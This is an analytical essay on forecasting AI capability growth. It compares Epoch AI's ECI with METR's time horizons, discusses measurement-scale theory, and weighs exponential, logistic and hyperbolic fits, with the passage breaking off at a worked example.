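AI's part in research has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people went from pasting in short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite its figures, which show that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

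OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of these agents rises from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August.

The amount of code written and the money spent on agents are mostly measures of input. Increases in them show that laboratories find the agents useful, but not that algorithms are improving faster. If effort grows rapidly and algorithmic progress doesn't speed up, the return to research is falling.

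In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what better agents or larger projects could do.

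In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who did the calibration call it very loose. They discuss several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Partial loops

A loop can also be strong in one part of AI development and do little for the rest. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls on the rest. AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, mathematics and code without becoming much better at work whose results are harder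 to judge.

In another loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. If revenue is a power law in capability and capability is a power law in compute, compute again follows dx/dt = k·x^p, where x is the stock of compute and p is the product of the two exponents. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research, but it is slower because someone has to build the data centres. For now investors provide most of the laboratories' budgets, so the loop also depends on how much they expect AI to earn.

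### From faster research to more capable AI

Even if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, capability could grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between, depending on the returns to compute. Genewein and colleagues say that recursive improvement could make growth faster in any of these cases and might make it hyperbolic. They cite the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly with time, although this finding depends on the benchmarks used.

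In finite systems, though, friction usually slows growth long before the formula reaches infinity, so the curve is S-shaped. Since the automation of AI research has only just begun, nobody knows where growth would slow. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero on fixed hardware, but sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

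The infinity matters less than the three formulas suggest if growth has a ceiling. If growth starts at the same 100% rate and stops once x has increased 1,000-fold, x reaches the ceiling in 5.0 years with p = 1.1, 6.9 years with exponential growth (p = 1), and 61 years with p = 0.5. Feedback strong enough to raise p from 1 to 1.1 therefore brings the date forward by less than two years, while feedback so weak that p is only 0.5 delays it by more than 50.

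## How the measure of progress shapes the curve

Unlike compute and money, capability has no natural unit, so a forecaster has to choose a measure for it. The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure.

### The same models on two measures

The table gives four leading models' ECI scores from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index and METR's figures for their 50% time horizons.

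| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | about 40 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 7.7 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the time horizon became 61 times as long. The timing of the progress also depends on the measure. o1 was 69% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the ECI, but only 17% in minutes of time horizon. o1 came 21 months after GPT-4, and GPT-5 came less than eight months after o1. Progress after o1 was therefore about a fifth faster than before in ECI points per month, and about 13 times as fast in minutes per month.

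Most of this disagreement disappears if we take the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does. Measured in doublings of the horizon, o1 was 59% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, each doubling went with roughly 5 ECI points when the index was new. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 works out at 4 points per doubling.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI, fitted a formula that connects the two measures:

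time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

C is capability on the study's own scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, and it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models' capability rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into exponential growth in the time horizon of 7.6-fold a year. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits the same kind of formula to a version of the index that Anthropic calculates for its own models.

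The ECI and the time horizon don't match perfectly, so they can't simply be two ways of expressing the same quantity. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both have an ECI of 150.0, but Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 50% longer in METR's January 2026 table.

### Where the ECI's unit comes from

The ECI formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

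C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

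A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The program uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't force the trend over time to be a straight line.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, however, so someone has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The predictions also stay the same if we multiply every C and D by ten and divide every slope by ten. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead fixes the capability scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-5's capability score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on Ho and colleagues' scale but only 19% higher on Epoch AI's.

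Differences between scores have a better foundation. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. The formula assumes that every benchmark follows this curve, differing only in position and steepness. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

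### Three kinds of scale

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the kinds of rescaling they allow. An ordinal scale, such as a ranking of chess players, gives only the order, so any rescaling that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so we may multiply all values by a positive constant and add another constant. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so we may only change the unit.

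Measurement theorists use these rules to test whether a claim about a quantity is meaningful. A claim passes only if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails, because 20°C is twice 10°C but those temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. "Today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's" passes, because switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't change whether it is true.

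The ECI is an interval scale if we accept its S-curve, and otherwise an ordinal one. The time horizon is a ratio scale for task length, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task in any unit, but it isn't necessarily a ratio scale for capability. An adult who knows 30,000 words has ten times the vocabulary of a child who knows 3,000, but few people would say the adult is ten times as good at the language. If all we know is that more capable models have longer horizons, the horizon is only an ordinal measure of capability.

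| Claim about capability | On an ordinal scale | On an interval scale | On a ratio scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A is ahead of model B | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| AI will reach a named level in 2030 | meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| Progress is linear | not meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | not meaningful | meaningful | meaningful |
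| Progress is exponential | not meaningful | not meaningful | meaningful |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | not meaningful | not meaningful | meaningful |

"The time horizon doubles every seven months" is a meaningful claim about task length, but it doesn't show that AI capability is growing exponentially. That claim would require a ratio scale of capability, which neither the ECI nor the time horizon provides.

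Predicted dates depend much less on the choice of measure than the shape of the curve does. For example, if the time horizon reaches one month in 2033, its logarithm reaches the logarithm of one month in the same year. The date at which a hyperbolic law becomes infinite also stays the same when we take logarithms.

Forecasters can also fix a level of capability and track how much compute or money it takes to reach it. They then need a capability scale only to tell whether two models are at the same level, while compute and dollars are already ratio scales. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. Rescaling the capability scale does not affect this kind of measure, but the estimate is rough. It rests on three families of Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction a year.

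A claim about AI progress can still change with the choice of tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with more coding benchmarks could therefore rank the same models differently.

### Sudden changes of pace

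Rescaling a measure can create or remove a gradual acceleration. For example, taking the logarithm of an exponential gives a straight line. A sudden break in a trend is harder to remove. If z = f(y) for some smooth f, then z's rate of change is f′(y) times y's. Because y is almost the same just before and just after the break, f′(y) is too. So if y's growth suddenly rises from 8 points a year to 15, z's growth rate also jumps by a factor of 15/8.

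The size of the acceleration over a longer period depends on the measure. Suppose the time horizon doubled every seven months for two years and then every four months for the next two. The average pace would rise 1.75-fold in doublings per year but about 69-fold in minutes gained per year. Even if the doubling time had stayed at seven months, the pace in minutes per year would have risen about 11-fold.

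Ho and colleagues estimate that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. They compare this with the change in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, the factor of 1.75 in the example. We should expect similar factors if the logarithm of the horizon is roughly linear in capability. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method for finding breaks falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

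A break could also appear on both measures because of the tasks they use. The argument about f assumes that the rescaling is smooth, but the link between capability and a measured score may not be. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around 2024, and these are the skills that reasoning models are best at. METR's tasks similarly combine very short software actions with much longer jobs, and the longer jobs may separate good models from mediocre ones more sharply. Both measures could then bend as models move from the older or shorter tasks to the newer or longer ones, even if underlying progress is steady. The ECI's slopes should correct for some of this, but only if the S-curve fits every benchmark. The agreement between the ECI and METR is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than agreement between two fully independent measures would be.

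### From error rates to time horizons

METR's method is similar to the ECI's, although their charts look different. In the logistic curve that METR fits, an agent's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. This is the ECI formula, with the log of the horizon as capability and the log of the task's length as difficulty. METR reports the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so its trend is exponential while the ECI's is linear.

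Empirically, difficulty for AI rises with the logarithm of human working time. One possible explanation is that a task at one level of difficulty often consists of several tasks from the level below, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each task contains three from the level below, the time needed triples with every level. An AI that climbed one level a year would triple its time horizon each year, even though its progress up the levels was linear.

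Another explanation concerns how errors add up. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that an agent has the same failure chance ε at every step regardless of what happened before, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. If we set this to one half, we get the 50% horizon in steps:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

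| Accuracy per step | Failure chance per step | 50% horizon in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Each row has a horizon about ten times as long as the row above, but the gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. On a benchmark of single steps, the last two gains would be barely visible.

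The horizon is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the chance of failure at each step, so it grows exponentially over time only if ε shrinks exponentially over time. This is a weaker claim than Sinha and colleagues' description of small gains in accuracy compounding into exponential improvements in task length. Measuring task length reveals an exponential decline in errors that a chart of accuracy hides, but the chain of steps doesn't produce the exponential.

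The same holds for compute. If the failure chance falls as a power law, ε = a·C^(−k), where C is now compute, the horizon rises as (0.69/a)·C^k, with the same exponent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's slope of 0.45 for the Llama and Qwen models would mean that ten times the compute removes about 65% of failures per step. If failures fell only as fast as Chinchilla's reducible loss, with an exponent of 0.154, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon by 43%. The mechanism therefore does not explain why failures fall as fast as they do. A plausible guess is that an agent fails at the kinds of step it has seen too few examples of, and that the share of such steps shrinks as a power law in training data. Since developers have increased their data exponentially, the horizon would then grow exponentially too.

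Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep performing a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. It then received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the smaller ones, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones from the same family, even though their first-step accuracy was almost the same.

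Models that reason before they answer did far better. In a version of the task that gave the whole list of words in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. GPT-5's horizon on this task is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but its ECI is only four to seven points higher, depending on the version of Gemini.

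Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their experiments contradict the formula's assumption of a constant chance of failure, since models that didn't reason first made mistakes more often as the task went on.

### Is progress linear or exponential?

People who call AI progress linear usually assume that capability grows with the logarithm of resources and that resources grow exponentially, which together give a straight line over time. A linear trend fits the ECI, and it arguably fits most people's impressions of successive models better than repeated doubling does.

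Recent versions of Claude provide the best argument for this position. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, those ten weeks would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before them. The exact figures are uncertain, but the same is true of any quantity that keeps more than doubling from one version to the next. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5.

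Linear progress in this sense doesn't have to level off, but its pace depends on how fast compute grows. If spending stopped rising around 2030 and the logarithm of compute then grew a third as fast as before, an improvement that used to take two and a half years would take seven and a half.

Whether returns to compute follow a power law or a logarithm also depends on the measure of progress. Scaling laws describe reducible loss as a power law, K·C^(−κ), where C is compute. The negative logarithm of that loss is κ·log C minus a constant, so progress measured this way has exactly logarithmic returns.

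The case for exponential progress is strongest when it concerns AI's effects. Economic value has a true zero and a unit, so it is meaningful to say that it grows exponentially, and each equal step in capability may multiply that value by making many more tasks possible. Defenders of the linear view reply that sales of any successful technology grow exponentially in its early years, whether or not the technology improves much. Rapid revenue growth at AI companies therefore doesn't prove that capability is growing exponentially.

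In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", but that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

It matters to this conclusion that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, rather than only exponentially. Suppose intelligence I equals ln R, where R is resources. If value grew as e^(aI), it would equal R^a, a power law in resources. With a = 0.5, spending 100 times as much would create only ten times the value, and exponential investment would soon become unprofitable. Super-exponential value eventually outgrows every power of R, so it would at some point justify the investment, whatever the constants.

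Altman offers no data for this claim, and his company depends on the investment it would justify. His "intelligence" also has no unit of its own. If we defined it as R instead of ln R, his first observation would describe proportional returns, but the forecast for value would stay the same. The claim that matters is about how value depends on resources, both of which we can measure in dollars.

Time horizons may not measure value directly, even though employers pay for labour by the hour. An assistant with twice the horizon may be much less than twice as useful, because most real projects are longer than its horizon and people still have to step in. They step in half as often, but each time they face twice as much code, which they understand less well and which fails in more complicated ways. Other parts of the job don't speed up at all. One informal guess is that doubling the horizon makes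 people only about 1.2 times as fast on long tasks.

This guess is compatible with the little evidence available. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to about three doublings of the horizon. If each doubling makes people 1.2 times as fast, three make them about 1.7 times as fast, which is within the range from METR's survey of technical workers and well below the estimate by Anthropic's engineers.

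A gain of 1.2 times per doubling would still be exponential growth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, productivity rises by 37% a year and doubles in a little over two years. Productivity would grow linearly only if each doubling of the horizon added a fixed amount to it instead of multiplying it. Distinguishing the two would take productivity measurements across several doublings, on the same kinds of work, because a single before-and-after comparison is consistent with both.

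## Choosing between curves that fit the same data

Two forecasters can plot METR's time horizon against release date and disagree about which curve the data follow. One may see an exponential, while the other sees a logistic curve about to level off, or growth that will eventually exceed any exponential. Measurements have so far settled only part of this dispute.

### METR's straight line

METR's original study fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

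log h = β₀ + β₁·d

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon and d is its release date. This exponential, with its seven-month doubling time, had an R² of 0.98 for the leading models of 2019 to 2025. METR also tried a straight line (with h in minutes) and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse.

A true exponential has the same doubling time over any stretch of the data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a second suite with more long tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later:

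| Models released since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, second suite | Growth per year, second suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of starting date has a large effect on forecasts, even when they are all exponential. Suppose the horizon was five hours at the end of 2025. Three years later, it would be about six weeks of full-time work with the 197-day doubling time, ten months with 131 days, and 13 years with 89 days. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses a later file of METR's results and gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so newer models haven't removed the gap.

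Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. Switching to the second suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the growth between them steeper. The second suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies another possible cause. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. When Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved, it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steadily improving model would therefore move through that range quickly. The best models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at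 the end of 2024.

But that can't be the whole explanation. o1's horizon of about 40 minutes was already past the flat stretch, and the horizon still doubled roughly every 100 days from o1 to GPT-5.

### A logistic curve through the same models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data support levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's first-suite horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

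The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential.

This looks like a clear win, but Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. The difference decides which models matter. On the first suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173. Compare two mistakes a curve could make:

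| Mistake | Added to the mean squared error, in minutes | Size of the error in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 at 0.5 minutes instead of 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 113 minutes instead of 173 | 240 | 0.6 |

The error for the newer model counts 150 times as much as the error for GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but about a thirtieth as much when measured in squared doublings. The score of 27 is therefore evidence that the logistic passes close to a handful of recent models, but it is almost no evidence of how well the curve fits the first five years.

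Logarithms suit these data better than raw minutes because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the horizon. A five-minute error that would be trivial for GPT-5 would be enormous for GPT-4. GPT-5's first-suite interval, for example, runs from 68 to 281 minutes, or about half to twice the central estimate of 138.

Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison of errors unfair, and point out that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, without offering a rigorous one of their own.

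### Testing the ceiling on later models

The paper doesn't state the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the first suite, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

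Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the newest model in the fit and scored 289 minutes on the same suite. That is above the ceiling, but the interval around that score runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone doesn't refute the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed ten weeks later and gives a better test. The exponentials below start from Opus 4.5's second-suite horizon of 320 minutes.

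| Curve | Predicted horizon for February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes | at most 3.3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 197 days | 6.8 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 7.7 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 9.2 hours |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The comparison with the logistic is imperfect because the task suite changed. Raising the logistic's ceiling by 55%, as much as the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon, puts it at about 5 hours, the bottom of the interval that Lee reports for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, about three times the raised ceiling. METR's tasks can't reliably measure how far above 16 hours the model's horizon is, but a true horizon of 5 hours is very unlikely.

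These results rule out a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but horizons could still level off at a few days or a few months. All three exponentials fall within the interval for Opus 4.6, so the result from one new model can rule out a low ceiling without determining the doubling time.

### Why a distant ceiling is hard to see

The formula for the logistic curve, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), shows why early data are so uninformative. Dividing it by the exponential that it resembles at first, K·e^(r(t − m)), gives

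logistic / exponential = 1 − y/K

so the shortfall, as a share of the exponential, equals the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic is only 10% below the exponential. Its growth rate falls by the same proportion, so a doubling time that started at seven months has lengthened to 7.8. At half the ceiling, the shortfall is 50% and the doubling time is 14 months.

METR's measurements are too uncertain to reveal a 10% departure from an exponential curve. On its second task suite, the confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and the interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. If time horizons had a ceiling of 120 hours, ten times the horizon of Opus 4.6, the measurements so far would look nearly the same as if there were no ceiling. METR gives a similar reason for not using a logistic curve, which is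 that tiny changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

The doubling times in METR's table are also getting shorter, whereas a single logistic curve should take longer to double as it rises. This makes a nearby ceiling less likely, but a new source of progress could hide the slowing of an old one.

### Growth in waves

Ge and colleagues built a second model on that idea:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

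b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

When factors multiply, their growth rates add. As one factor levels off, overall growth slows to the combined rate of the others, unless a new factor appears. In this model, reasoning appeared in September 2024 with o1-preview, just as progress in base models was slowing. Continued exponential growth then depends on another breakthrough of similar size, and Ge and colleagues say that only people who know the field can judge whether one will follow.

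The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. If we extend the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both curves predict a time horizon of roughly six hours that July. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already twice that in February, so both curves were too low.

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in 2026, though a logistic curve is still rising fast five months after its inflection point. Models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. A curve fitted to tasks that a program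 can check may therefore not describe progress on other work.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add logistic curves together instead of multiplying them. Each curve stands for one wave of AI technology:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

In one study, researchers fitted a curve to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and checked it against the number of AI papers posted online. They estimate that the current wave of AI development was growing fastest around 2024, and they expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

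This is weak evidence about capability, because a field can produce fewer notable systems while each one improves faster than before. The formula is also very flexible, since it uses ten fitted numbers to describe three waves. The data end in 2023, just before the supposed peak in speed, when a logistic is hard to tell from an exponential.

### Will horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Other forecasters expect the line on METR's chart to bend upwards. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. In the first two years, though, it grows about 16-fold, compared with 11-fold for a steady seven-month doubling. That gap is within METR's margin of error for a single model, so early data don't distinguish these curves well either.

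In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* (2025), Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that such a fit to the existing measurements deserves no more than about 5% weight. Hilton does think horizons may eventually accelerate as AI speeds up AI research. The dispute is over whether the data available then were already evidence of that acceleration.

His main reason is the temporary boost from reinforcement learning, which can explain the faster recent trend. He also points out that the data points are few, that many come from closely related models, and that a measure affected by so many things is likely to fluctuate around any trend. The theoretical argument is that a model gets feedback half as often when training on tasks twice as long, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the compute. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in the horizon.

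A forecaster from the group behind *AI 2027* replied that the data do little to distinguish the two curves and that the case for acceleration is mainly conceptual. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks requires new skills in planning and in catching one's own mistakes, but someone who could make steady progress for a million years would hardly need new skills to continue for ten million. Later doublings should therefore be easier than earlier ones.

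Hilton doubts that any skill is enough for tasks of every length, because a ten-million-year project requires combining ten very intricate million-year projects as well as completing them. Even if the longer task were just the ten shorter ones done in sequence, a system that completed each one 99% of the time would complete all ten only about 90% of the time.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. An AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon *relative to people*, but its horizon on METR's measure could still be finite, because METR measures absolute success and people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the human-relative horizon is probably growing hyperbolically while METR's measure is growing exponentially.

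METR also calculates task lengths from successful human attempts, which can understate the difficulty of very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had failed before him. People can't reliably prove a conjecture like that in seven years, so an AI could fail to do so and still match the best people. Its horizon on METR's measure could then still be finite, which weakens the argument that the curve must bend upwards for AI to reach that level.

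Mathematics may be the best evidence against Hilton's position, as he has since acknowledged. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described a tenfold yearly increase in the length of problems that models could solve, from about 10 minutes for a qualifying competition to 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Extending the trend gave about 15 hours for 2026. Brown expected models to solve a Millennium Prize problem perhaps in 2028, but by his account they did so much sooner.

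Hilton says a careful study confirming this break would be substantial evidence against his argument. But people rarely hear about the problems AI fails to solve, and some problems that are hard for people may suit AI unusually well. According to one reply to Hilton, Epoch AI's mathematics index shows no obvious acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. For now, the mathematical results are a good reason to give Hilton's opponents more than a 5% chance of being right, but not to adopt their curve.

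### Which tests can separate the curves

Hindcasting, the method used to compare Moore's law with Wright's, also works for curves of AI capability. Epoch AI used it to test eight curves on four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch scored each curve mainly by its error over the six months after the data it was fitted to.

On three of the four measures, including METR's, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. For the METR data, this means two exponentials with different doubling times. Several faster-growing curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts, a single straight line did best.

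This is better evidence of a change of pace than any fit to the whole dataset. However, a straight line was the slowest-growing of Epoch AI's eight candidates, so the comparison could not have favoured a logistic curve. Six months is also too short to distinguish curves that take several years to diverge.

Forecasts registered in advance are harder to adjust after the fact, and recent ones have mostly been too low. At the beginning of 2026, the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month after making a set of forecasts, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they already seemed much too conservative.

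Forecasts also underestimated progress on tasks that models complete without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model, released that September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Both errors count against the slower trends, but neither shows whether growth has moved to a faster exponential or will keep accelerating.

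Hilton proposes a simple, testable rule. A one-year forecast should extend the exponential from the last year of data, and a five-year forecast should use the last five years. This allows for a temporary burst without assuming that it will last. The table for Opus 4.6 gives the rule some support, since the fastest exponential came closest, but this is only one model, and its interval is wide.

Where the curves still agree, a mechanism that explains the trend can help choose between them, because it predicts more than the next few points. If the recent speed comes from the expansion of reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If long tasks require few new skills, doubling times should instead keep getting shorter as horizons pass a week and then a month. Testing either prediction will require many more long tasks that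 people have completed under timed conditions.

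## What makes one forecast more optimistic than another

Even when two forecasters have each chosen a curve, it can be hard to say which forecaster is more optimistic about the speed of AI progress, because one forecast may be faster than the other in some senses and slower in others.

### Five senses of "more optimistic"

Take two forecasts, A and B, of the same rising quantity, such as the time horizon. A could be more optimistic than B in any of these senses:

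| Sense | Example |
| --- | --- |
| higher level at a given date | A predicts a longer horizon than B for the end of 2030 |
| earlier date for a given level | A predicts a one-month horizon in 2029, B in 2033 |
| ahead at every date | A is above B from now on |
| ahead eventually | A is above B after some date, and stays there |
| lower cost for a given level | A predicts that an AI will do a one-month task for less money |

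The first two senses agree at any single point on the curves. If forecast A is above forecast B at the end of 2030, A must already have passed the level that B reaches then. But a forecast that is ahead in 2030 can be behind in 2040, so unless one forecast is ahead at every date, which one is more optimistic may depend on the date or level chosen.

Exponential forecasts are more optimistic than power-law forecasts in the fourth sense, "ahead eventually". This sense is the least useful for planning because it gives no date. Cost is separate, since the forecast with the earliest dates can also have the highest prices.

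### A power law that leads for 16 years

Suppose one forecaster expects a quantity to grow as (1 + t)^4, where t is the number of years from now, and another expects it to double every year, as 2^t. Both forecasts start at 1 when t = 0.

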